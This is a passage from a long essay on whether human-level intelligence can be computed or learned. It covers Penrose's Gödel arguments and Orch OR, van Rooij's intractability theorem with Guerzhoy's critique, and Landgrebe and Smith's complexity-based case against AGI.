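In conversation with Lucas, Putnam similarly suggested that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel statement. Lucas objected that people do not assert everything. He argued that they withdraw something when they notice a contradiction, so their inconsistencies are more like occasional malfunctions than part of their design. He added that a machine that corrected its errors would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

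That last claim is doubtful. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold separately studied machines that may change their answers. For example, a program could try to identify which other programs will run for ever. It starts with the answer "for ever" for each program, runs that program, and changes the answer if the program stops. It ends up with the right answer in every case, although no machine can list all the programs that run for ever. Its final answers therefore fall outside Gödel's conditions. The program cannot determine which of its current answers are final, but people are often in the same position.

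Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his second book, accepted that mathematicians make errors but said the errors are correctable. One critic, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, had cited Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for years before someone found the flaw. Penrose answered that such cases assume an ideal standard of correctness, which people can recognise given enough time. His argument is about what human understanding could reach in principle. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse too.

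In making this defence, Penrose concedes that it may "seem not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational even if the ideal they aim at is not. He asks how a purely computational creature could strive for such an ideal. That is a fair question, but to count as generally intelligent, a machine would only need to match actual people, errors included.

### Penrose's versions of 1989 and 1994

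In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose tried to close the gap in Lucas's argument. He reasoned that if mathematicians followed an algorithm, it would have to be so obscure that they could never know it was valid. But mathematical proofs break down into steps that anyone can check, so he concluded that mathematicians do not follow an algorithm. Penrose confused a proof with the process that finds it. Each line of a proof can be simple even if the brain that produced it is too complicated for anyone to fully understand.

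Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, made a related criticism of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose assumed that a system matching human reasoning would consist of axioms and rules whose validity people could inspect. Chalmers pointed out that the system might instead be a whole-brain simulation or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can translate any such system into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original system.

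Penrose thinks such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist. It would have to cope with mathematics far beyond anything that affected our ancestors' survival, so natural selection could not have favoured it directly. He suggests that selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That is plausible, but selection could favour such a capacity whether or not it is computable.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which Chalmers considered much harder to answer. It uses Penrose's version of Gödel's theorem, which is about computations that never stop. Suppose a procedure A examines programs and halts only when it has correctly established that a program will run for ever on a given input. If every program is numbered, A can be applied to each program running on its own number. Doing this is itself a program, with some number k. If A halted when applied to program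 k running on input k, that computation would have to run for ever. But A would be carrying out that same computation, so the computation would also have halted. This is a contradiction, so A never halts in this case and the computation runs for ever. Anyone who trusts A can establish this, although A cannot.

In the new argument, a mathematician supposes that a system F captures every method of proof open to human beings, or "I am F" for short. Human methods of proof are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths, so F is sound. Adding the supposition "I am F" to F gives a larger system, F′, which must also be sound. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just shown that it is true, using only human methods and the supposition "I am F", which are all that F′ contains. The mathematician can therefore do something F′ cannot, and so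 is not F.

The argument does not require anyone to inspect F and see that it is consistent, but it does assume that people know their own reasoning to be sound. Chalmers traced the trouble to this assumption and, with help from Daryl McCullough, showed that it produces a contradiction even without any claim about machines. The contradiction arises for a reasoner who can do arithmetic, follows the ordinary rules of logic, knows what it believes and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. We can construct a sentence S that means "I do not believe S". The reasoner can work out that if it believed S, it would believe both that it believed S and that it did not. Since it is certain that it believes no contradictions, it concludes that it does not believe S. That conclusion is S, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself.

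This happens to any such reasoner, computational or not, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument need not count against "I am F". Penrose replied that the paradox arises only if the reasoner may judge any sentence at all. He restricts his argument to statements of the form "this computation never stops", and S is not one of these. An imaginary oracle that always judged such statements correctly could trust itself without contradiction.

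Logicians have since tried to write the argument out in full. This is difficult because the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth, which is how paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a consistent system with such a notion and found that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. The system can neither prove nor refute the claim that the mind surpasses every machine. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends two steps that Koellner rejected but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation. It constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by relying on a feature it calls pathological.

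Someone can reject the proof and still doubt that the mind is a computer. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration rather than by mechanically searching every possible derivation. He thought machines could not share this kind of understanding, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen his belief that the mind is not a computer.

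### From Gödel to quantum gravity

Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that human thought may be computation in some wider sense, but not a kind that a Turing machine could match. Penrose is not arguing for a soul, and if the brain is physical and does something no computer can, some physical process must be non-computable. The known laws of physics do not obviously provide one. A conventional computer can simulate quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, although the time needed may grow enormously, and it could eventually solve any problem that a quantum computer can.

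Penrose therefore looked to a gap in quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being in two places, but a measurement always finds it in one of them. In standard quantum theory, the outcome is random. Penrose proposed that gravity causes superpositions to collapse on their own after a time of about τ = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The larger E is, the sooner the superposition collapses. He also suggested that the outcome is neither random nor computable, but he did not work out a theory of what determines it.

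Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested microtubules to Penrose as a possible site in the brain. These hollow protein tubes, about 25 nanometres across, help cells keep their shape and move materials around. In the mid-1990s Penrose and Hameroff proposed that proteins in the microtubules of neurons enter superpositions, and that the cell co-ordinates, or "orchestrates", their collapse. They called the theory orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR) and identified each collapse with a moment of conscious experience. In one version these moments occur about 40 times a second, so each superposition has to last about 25 milliseconds.

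### Could a superposition last long enough?

When an object in a superposition interacts with nearby molecules, its quantum effects quickly become undetectable, a process called decoherence. Builders of quantum computers work hard to prevent decoherence, often by cooling their devices to near absolute zero, whereas the brain is warm and wet.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain. He considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, and an electrical disturbance in a superposition of positions along a microtubule. By his estimate, collisions with ions and water molecules, and the electrical pull of more distant ions, would destroy both superpositions far too quickly for them to affect thought.

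Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. Orch OR involves proteins in superposed shapes, not a disturbance spread along the tube. They changed his figures for the distance between the superposed states, the electric charges and the surrounding material, and calculated that the superpositions would last much longer. They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula gives longer-lasting superpositions at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists normally observe.

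| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Decoherence of a firing and non-firing neuron (Tegmark) | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Tegmark) | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Decoherence in a microtubule (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Brain processes relevant to thought (Tegmark) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ |
| Superposition in the 40-per-second version of Orch OR | 0.025 |

Even the corrected time is at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond superposition. Hagan and his colleagues proposed several ways to close the gap, including ordered water around the microtubules, a screening layer of ions and a form of error correction. Tegmark's calculation does not refute every version of the theory, but the theory's defenders need these protections to exist in living neurons, which calculations alone cannot establish.

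The gravitational part of the theory has a separate problem. If gravity makes superpositions collapse in the simplest way physicists have proposed, charged particles should jitter and give off faint radiation. An experiment deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, published in 2021, detected too little radiation and ruled that version out. Penrose had not specified a process that would produce radiation, so his proposal survives, though in a form harder to test.

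### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics might work by acting on them. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then exposed them to the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. The treated rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright. Losing this reflex is the standard sign that a rat has become unconscious. The researchers concluded that isoflurane acts at least partly through microtubules, as Orch OR predicts.

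The experiment did not measure a superposition, and other theories could predict the same result. Neurons use microtubules to carry materials to their synapses, so a drug that alters them could change how the brain responds to anaesthetic without any quantum effect. Isoflurane also has several other targets, including ion channels and receptors.

Another experiment in 2024 did look for a quantum effect. Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues studied tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light, in microtubules outside living cells. They found signs of superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively, and it persisted at room temperature. This weakens the claim that warm biological material is too disordered for any collective quantum behaviour. But the experiment measured light emission, not the superposed protein shapes that Orch OR requires, and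 it did not connect the effect to anything a neuron does. Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the evidence taken together supports a quantum theory of consciousness.

Finding long-lasting superpositions in the microtubules of conscious animals would be a major discovery, and simulating a brain might then require a quantum computer. It would not show that the brain does anything non-computable, because ordinary quantum processes are computable. Measurements of the brain's behaviour could not settle the matter alone either, since for any finite set of results there is a program that reproduces it. Penrose would need a well-tested theory of collapse with non-computable laws, and evidence that neurons use this kind of collapse.

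Orch OR also has trouble explaining consciousness, which was one of its main purposes. Chalmers observed that if it is mysterious why a computation should produce experience, it is just as mysterious why a quantum process in a microtubule should.

### Does machine-produced mathematics settle the argument?

AI systems now solve hard competition problems and contribute to research mathematics. This refutes the view that Gödel's theorem prevents computers from ever being good at mathematics, but it doesn't refute Lucas. He expected machines to outdo people at most arithmetic and claimed only that each machine would miss at least one truth a mind could see, however many theorems it proved.

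Human mathematics does not settle the question in Lucas's favour either. Penrose points out that people who trust the standard axioms of set theory can also accept that those axioms are consistent, which the axioms cannot prove. But a programmer can give a computer that statement as an extra axiom, and can do the same with any theorem a person proves. So no list of theorems people have proved, however long, could show that people are doing something no machine can do.

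## Has it been proved that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Van Rooij and her colleagues grant that the mind is a computation, and they do not rely on Gödel. Their 2024 paper claims to prove that no feasible amount of time or data would be enough to produce a human-like mind by training on examples of human behaviour. If they are right, the result applies to language models and every machine-learning method anyone might invent later. The proof uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

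### What "NP-hard" means

Suppose a host has three tables and wants to seat the guests so that no two enemies share one. With n guests there are 3ⁿ seating plans. A computer that tries a billion plans a second would need these times:

| Guests | Possible plans | Time to try them all | Pairs of guests to check in one plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 milliseconds | 45 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 seconds | 190 |
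| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385 years | 780 |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 trillion years | 1,770 |

Checking a finished plan stays easy, but each extra guest triples the number of possible plans. Some methods are faster than trying every plan, but on the hardest guest lists, the work required by every known method still grows exponentially with the number of guests. Quanta Magazine (2023) makes the same point with sudoku, where a solution is easy to check but may take a lot of trial and error to find.

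Computer scientists call a method fast, or "polynomial-time", if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The seating problem is NP-hard. Most experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, which is the P ≠ NP conjecture.

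Theorists use a reduction to show that a new problem is hard. They prove that anyone with a fast method for the new problem could use it to solve an old problem already known to be hard.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

The imaginary engineer in the paper, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia has a memory limit K and must find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), A must satisfy:

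Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from 𝒟ₙ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 𝒟 | The distribution of examples, meaning how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs |
| s and n | A situation, written as a string of n binary digits. More complex situations need a larger n |
| 𝒟ₙ | The distribution for situations of length n |
| B | All the behaviours that A could produce |
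| Bₛ | The behaviours that a person might show in situation s |
| \|Bₛ\|/\|B\| | The success rate of choosing a behaviour at random |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability that the training produces such an A |

Both ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose each situation is 10,000 digits long, there are two possible behaviours, only one of which is human-like, and d = 1. Ingenia then succeeds if one training run in 10,000 produces an AI that chooses the human-like behaviour 50.01% of the time.

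Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, and a suitable algorithm certainly exists. The finished AI may also run quickly, so the difficulty lies only in finding it. Real engineers work with text scraped from the internet, often without its context. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But they assume that human behaviour has a stable distribution to sample from. Landgrebe and Smith deny this because they think the mind is non-ergodic, meaning that its past does not fix the odds for its future.

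### The proof of the Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, along with a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program no longer than k gets every label right.
- **Chance:** no program of that size is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

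The extra term in the second case is tiny. For n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. A simple rule can scramble its input so thoroughly that its labels look random.

The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a fast learning method M that solves AI-by-Learning.
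2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, set K = k, and run M on the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

After enough runs, M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in the perfect case, but no such program exists in the chance case. This procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even by methods that use randomness. Under that assumption, M cannot exist and AI-by-Learning is intractable. The paper calls this the Ingenia theorem.

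They conclude from it that any AI engineers produce in practice will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", and that if a system looks human-like, nobody has tested it hard enough. They call such systems "decoys". They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because if making the pieces and joining them were both tractable, making the whole would be tractable too.

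### Guerzhoy's refutation

The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024; revised journal version 2026) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that 𝒟 changes its meaning during the argument. In the description of Ingenia's task, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, M must learn whatever distribution the puzzle contains. Step 2 would fail if a method were excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on scrambled strings, and such a method could exist.

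The authors have therefore proved that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that a fast process could generate. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions cannot feasibly be learned from examples. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, are the usual example. The proof does not show that human behaviour is also infeasible to learn from examples.

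Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can learn. The proof uses no fact about people, so every step stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Yet a neural network learned to classify ImageNet's photographs well in 2012. In case that success was a fluke, Guerzhoy offers an easier task, separating images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. The argument would imply that this is intractable too.

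Ingenia's low bar causes a similar difficulty. If the theorem applied to human writing, no feasible method could learn to pick a plausible next word even slightly more often than chance as the texts grew longer. Language models do this far more often than chance, and longer passages usually help them. The authors explicitly include language among the abilities their result covers, which weakens the possible defence that writing is only a small part of human behaviour.

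The lower-bound claim fails for the same reason as the reduction. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn whatever distribution is given may make it much harder.

A correct proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Some regularities in that behaviour are obvious. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and people rarely produce strings of random letters. Each regularity rules out many of the distributions that van Rooij and her colleagues' proof allows. Guerzhoy claims only that they have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable. He does not claim that it has enough structure to be learnable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

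### Hardest cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. If the host's guests can fit at two tables, a computer can find a plan almost at once. It seats one guest, puts that guest's enemies at the other table, puts *their* enemies back at the first, and continues until everyone has a seat. Guerzhoy's own example is SAT, the problem of finding values that make a set of logical conditions true. SAT is NP-hard, but easy when each condition involves only two variables.

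Another reason a theorem of this kind cannot single out human behaviour is that complexity theory measures how a method performs on a whole family of problems, not how hard it is for engineers to discover one particular program. The authors grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would solve the problem instantly for this one distribution, though nobody knows which program to print. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that results about fully general solutions have no practical bearing on the limits of either AI or people.

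That goes too far, because some problems are hard in typical cases as well. Encryption depends on this, since a code would be useless if it were hard to break only for a few keys. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI and other advances now deliver most of the good consequences of P = NP while the codes remain unbroken. Computers can handle many problems that are intractable in the worst case, but not the ones people designed to be hard. To apply the Ingenia theorem to people, someone would have to show that learning human behaviour is more like breaking a code than like seating guests at two tables.

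### Attempts to save the proof

Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy, but he discusses one defence that he finds in their paper and in a post by van Rooij on X. The theorem covers only distributions that a fast process could generate, which would include human behaviour if the mind is an efficient computation. This restriction excludes pure noise, but it still allows hash functions and endless distributions of gibberish that no person would produce.

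Another defence would be that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because they have so little working memory. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the written steps may appear in the training data and make the algorithm easy to learn. The unlearnable parts might also be of no interest. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key, no AI could learn to predict the output, but neither could another person. A machine does not need to guess someone's key to be as intelligent as they are.

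Van Rooij has stated the result more carefully. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, reported a talk in which she presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The claim has since become stronger. The 2024 paper limited its forecast to the next few decades. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. They rely on the theorem again and write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but they do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection in the main text. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release for the article, van Rooij said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition".

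Their advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. A model can predict what people do without working the way people do, just as sailors had tide tables long before anyone could explain the tides.

### The "no free lunch" theorems

People in this debate also sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. In machine learning, these theorems imply that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other on average across all possible problems.

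Suppose a learner knows that the string 00 has the label 0, while 01 and 10 have the label 1, and it has to guess the label of 11. The answer is 1 if the rule is "at least one digit is 1", but 0 if the rule is "exactly one digit is 1". Both rules fit the examples equally well, so a learner with no preference between them can only guess at random. More data do not help if every rule is equally likely. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. After a learner has seen the labels of 1,000 of them, there are still 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to label the other 24, and exactly half of these give the label 0 to any particular unseen string.

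Every successful learner therefore needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The convolutional network that learned ImageNet in 2012 detected the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This bias suits photographs, where an edge or an eye may appear anywhere, but it would be no use if someone had shuffled the labels at random.

The theorems are correct, but the average they describe includes vast numbers of problems that nobody will ever meet. Almost every possible black-and-white image looks like static, and almost every possible labelling has no pattern. The theorems apply to human brains as well as computers, so if they ruled out generally intelligent machines, they would also rule out generally intelligent people.

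A commenter on *paradigms for computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real world might be learnable because, if the laws of physics are simple, a short program could in principle describe it, which limits how complicated its problems can be. This is a reason to expect patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them. Cryptographic hash functions also have short programs and run on ordinary physical computers, yet patterns in their output are very hard to find.

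The Ingenia theorem is stronger than "no free lunch" because it shows that hard cases exist even among labels that follow a short, efficient rule. Guerzhoy acknowledges that inductive biases are not the direct flaw in the proof, but any repair would have to show that no feasible bias suits human behaviour. He also accepts that engineers may never find a good bias.

### The argument from evolution

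Human intelligence already exists, so Guerzhoy thinks a physicalist who says producing it is intractable for every physical process must either doubt that P ≠ NP or believe that an exponentially unlikely event happened. He finds doubting P ≠ NP more reasonable. But P = NP would mean only that fast methods exist, and natural selection would still have had to use one. The simpler conclusion for a physicalist is that producing intelligence was never intractable.

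Scale alone cannot explain evolution's success, although one reply is that billions of years and an enormous number of organisms let it run a search that no company could. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices. Even with 10⁴⁰ separate trials, a blind search could cover every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, since 2¹³³ is roughly 10⁴⁰, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Evolution must have had a much better method than blind search, and natural selection is one, because it keeps partial successes and builds on them.

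The reply does succeed against a more optimistic conclusion. A task can be tractable in the theorist's sense and still require far more resources than anyone has. If evolution really needed something like 10⁴⁰ trials, its success would show that a route to human-like intelligence exists, but not that engineers could follow it in practice.

Guerzhoy mentions another possible answer, a selection effect. If the universe is large enough, even an exponentially unlikely event may happen in some places, and only those places will contain anyone to wonder about it. People would then find intelligence on their own planet however rare it was. This possibility is hard to exclude, so the existence of human beings cannot by itself show that intelligence evolves easily. But the selection effect gives no reason to think that intelligence is that improbable.

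The most serious objection is that evolution, unlike Ingenia, did not have to reconstruct minds from samples of their behaviour. Making something can be much easier than working out how it was made, just as encrypting a message is easier than breaking the code. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, argue similarly that complexity could prevent scientists from ever explaining the mind in physical terms, even if the mind is entirely physical. Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij analysed an idealised version of the scientist's task, inferring what processes might produce a system's behaviour, and found it intractable too.

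Children are a better comparison than evolution. They learn to speak and behave like the people around them within a few years, largely from examples. Evolution has already shaped their brains, but that only means they start with a good inductive bias. If the mind is a computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues grant, then a simulated child would also be a learning method, and Ingenia may use any method. If we read the theorem as a claim about human behaviour, it would imply that children cannot learn that behaviour. Engineers do not know how to build a child's inductive bias into a machine, and it is a separate question whether they could ever model the brain well enough to copy it.

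## Is the mind too complex for any computer model?

Engineers who could not learn human behaviour from examples might try to copy the brain instead. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is impossible too, and that the same obstacle blocks every other route to AGI. They first made the case about conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue, so no program can implement one, and that a machine without this ability would not be an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument to intelligence as a whole:

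1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. To engineer intelligence at that level, someone would have to emulate such a system in software.
3. Software can only run mathematical models.
4. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough to emulate them.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) applies the argument to LLMs and adds a chapter on the limits of physics.

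Landgrebe and Smith call their strict materialism "nomological monism". They think the mind, like a storm, is physical, but that human mathematics cannot fully describe either one. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming this barrier would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus.

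### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from equations. They class a nuclear reactor as a logic system until it goes out of control. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that they attribute to complex systems:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts and boundaries change, and new kinds of part appear |
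| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part play different roles, as proteins do in a cell |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states do not predict the path the system takes |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting |
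| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones |

Chaos may keep faster computers from helping. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days.

Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, accepts that most such systems can't be solved exactly, but doubts that good approximations are always impossible. Nobody has a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity, yet NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, about 7 million miles away, and changed its path. Landgrebe and Smith can answer this example because they accept that the solar system behaves much like a logic system. DART shows that engineers can manage without an exact solution, but it doesn't show that brains are as easy to approximate as orbits.

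### Ergodicity and the shrinking fortune

Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at many examples at once:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of a quantity X over time in a single case, and E[X] is its average over all possible cases. Dice are ergodic in this sense, because rolling one die a million times gives about the same average as rolling a million dice once. More formally, there is no way to divide an ergodic system's possible states into two regions, each with nonzero probability, so that the system never crosses from one to the other.

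Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. For players who each start with $100, the two figures soon separate:

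| Rounds played | Average wealth of all possible players | Wealth of the typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 10 | $163 | $59 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players are ahead, but a few of them have won so much that they pull up the average. Someone who judged the game by that average would badly overestimate their own prospects.

The game is still easy to model. A few lines of code can simulate it, and the logarithm of the multiplier is ergodic, since its average over a long game settles at the expected value. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and warn that real complex systems are less regular. Their argument has to rest on the other features of those systems, above all on unknown rules that keep changing.

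### From ergodicity to distribution shift

A developer trains a model f by lowering its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a situation, yᵢ is the right response, and ℓ measures how far the model's response is from yᵢ. The developer wants a low average error on situations the model will meet later. Statistical theory can guarantee that a low average error on the training examples leads to this if there are enough examples and the later situations come from the same distribution. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always involves distribution shift, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. They conclude that no training set can be an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

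However, a machine may still succeed without a guarantee of success. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no statistical guarantee of driving safely in Lisbon, but will probably manage, because much of what they learned still applies. To show that a machine must fail, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing useful carries over from its training.

Non-ergodicity is also different from distribution shift, and a model can learn from non-ergodic data. Suppose half the texts in a collection are about Harry Potter, the other half are about Willy Wonka, and no text switches between them. The collection is non-ergodic because no single text, however long, resembles the average of the whole collection. When predicting the first name in a text, a model can do no better than give each hero a 50% chance. Once it has seen the name, it can predict the rest of the text much better.

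This example comes from *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), which proves that ordinary training pushes a model towards adapting in this way. The lowest loss a model can achieve on each token is the remaining uncertainty about that token, given everything before it. For a source with stable statistics, more context never increases this uncertainty and usually reduces it. A model that predicts as well as possible must therefore use the context to work out what kind of source it is reading. The researchers trained small networks on artificial data for which they could calculate the ideal loss at each position, and the networks' losses approached that ideal.

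Riechers and colleagues studied only situations from the same distribution as the training data, so they did not show that models can handle distribution shift. Their result does show that non-ergodicity alone does not make human behaviour unlearnable. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim that human life keeps producing situations so unlike the past that nothing learned from it helps.

### Could a computer simulate the brain's physics?

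Many physicalists think any argument that AGI is impossible must be flawed, because the brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physics. This reasoning relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The original Church-Turing thesis is the mathematical claim that a Turing machine can compute anything an idealised person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical version, in which a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He showed that conventional computers do not strictly meet this standard for quantum systems, and described a universal quantum computer that would.

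The argument is that the brain is a finite physical system and, like any other quantum system, changes according to a law. For an isolated system, that law is U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H describes the system's energy and U(t) turns its current state into its state after a time t. A universal quantum computer can reproduce these changes to any desired accuracy, so it could in principle simulate a brain.

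Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and they think physics offers only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have *proved* that AGI is possible. But Landgrebe and Smith claim to have proved it impossible, and an open conjecture is enough to cast doubt on that. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of the blog, makes this criticism and describes the book as resting "very strong conclusions atop strong but leaky propositions".

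Their strongest reply is that nobody could get the data a simulation needs. A programmer would have to know H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and would also have to include the brain's surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them.

That objection is convincing against copying a brain particle by particle, but a useful simulation might need much less detail, though nobody knows how much. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer notes that a single neuron contains about 100,000 types of RNA molecule, and that in 2023 scientists still could not model the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although they had mapped all the connections between its 302 neurons. But the brain also runs the rest of the body, and it is unclear how many of its processes matter for intelligence.

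Finally, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would follow a single path through a non-ergodic world and could not forecast that world. This reply fails because the same is true of every living person. An exact simulation that received sights and sounds as a brain does would respond as the original brain would, so it would have general intelligence if people do.

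### What the universal approximation theorems prove

Some defenders of AGI appeal to a mathematical result about neural networks instead of physics. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with one layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. In a later and more general form, the theorem covers networks that compute

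g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where A, b and C are the adjustable numbers and σ is a fixed continuous function applied to each hidden unit. If σ is not a polynomial, then for any continuous target and any error ε above zero, some network of this kind stays within ε of the target over the whole range.

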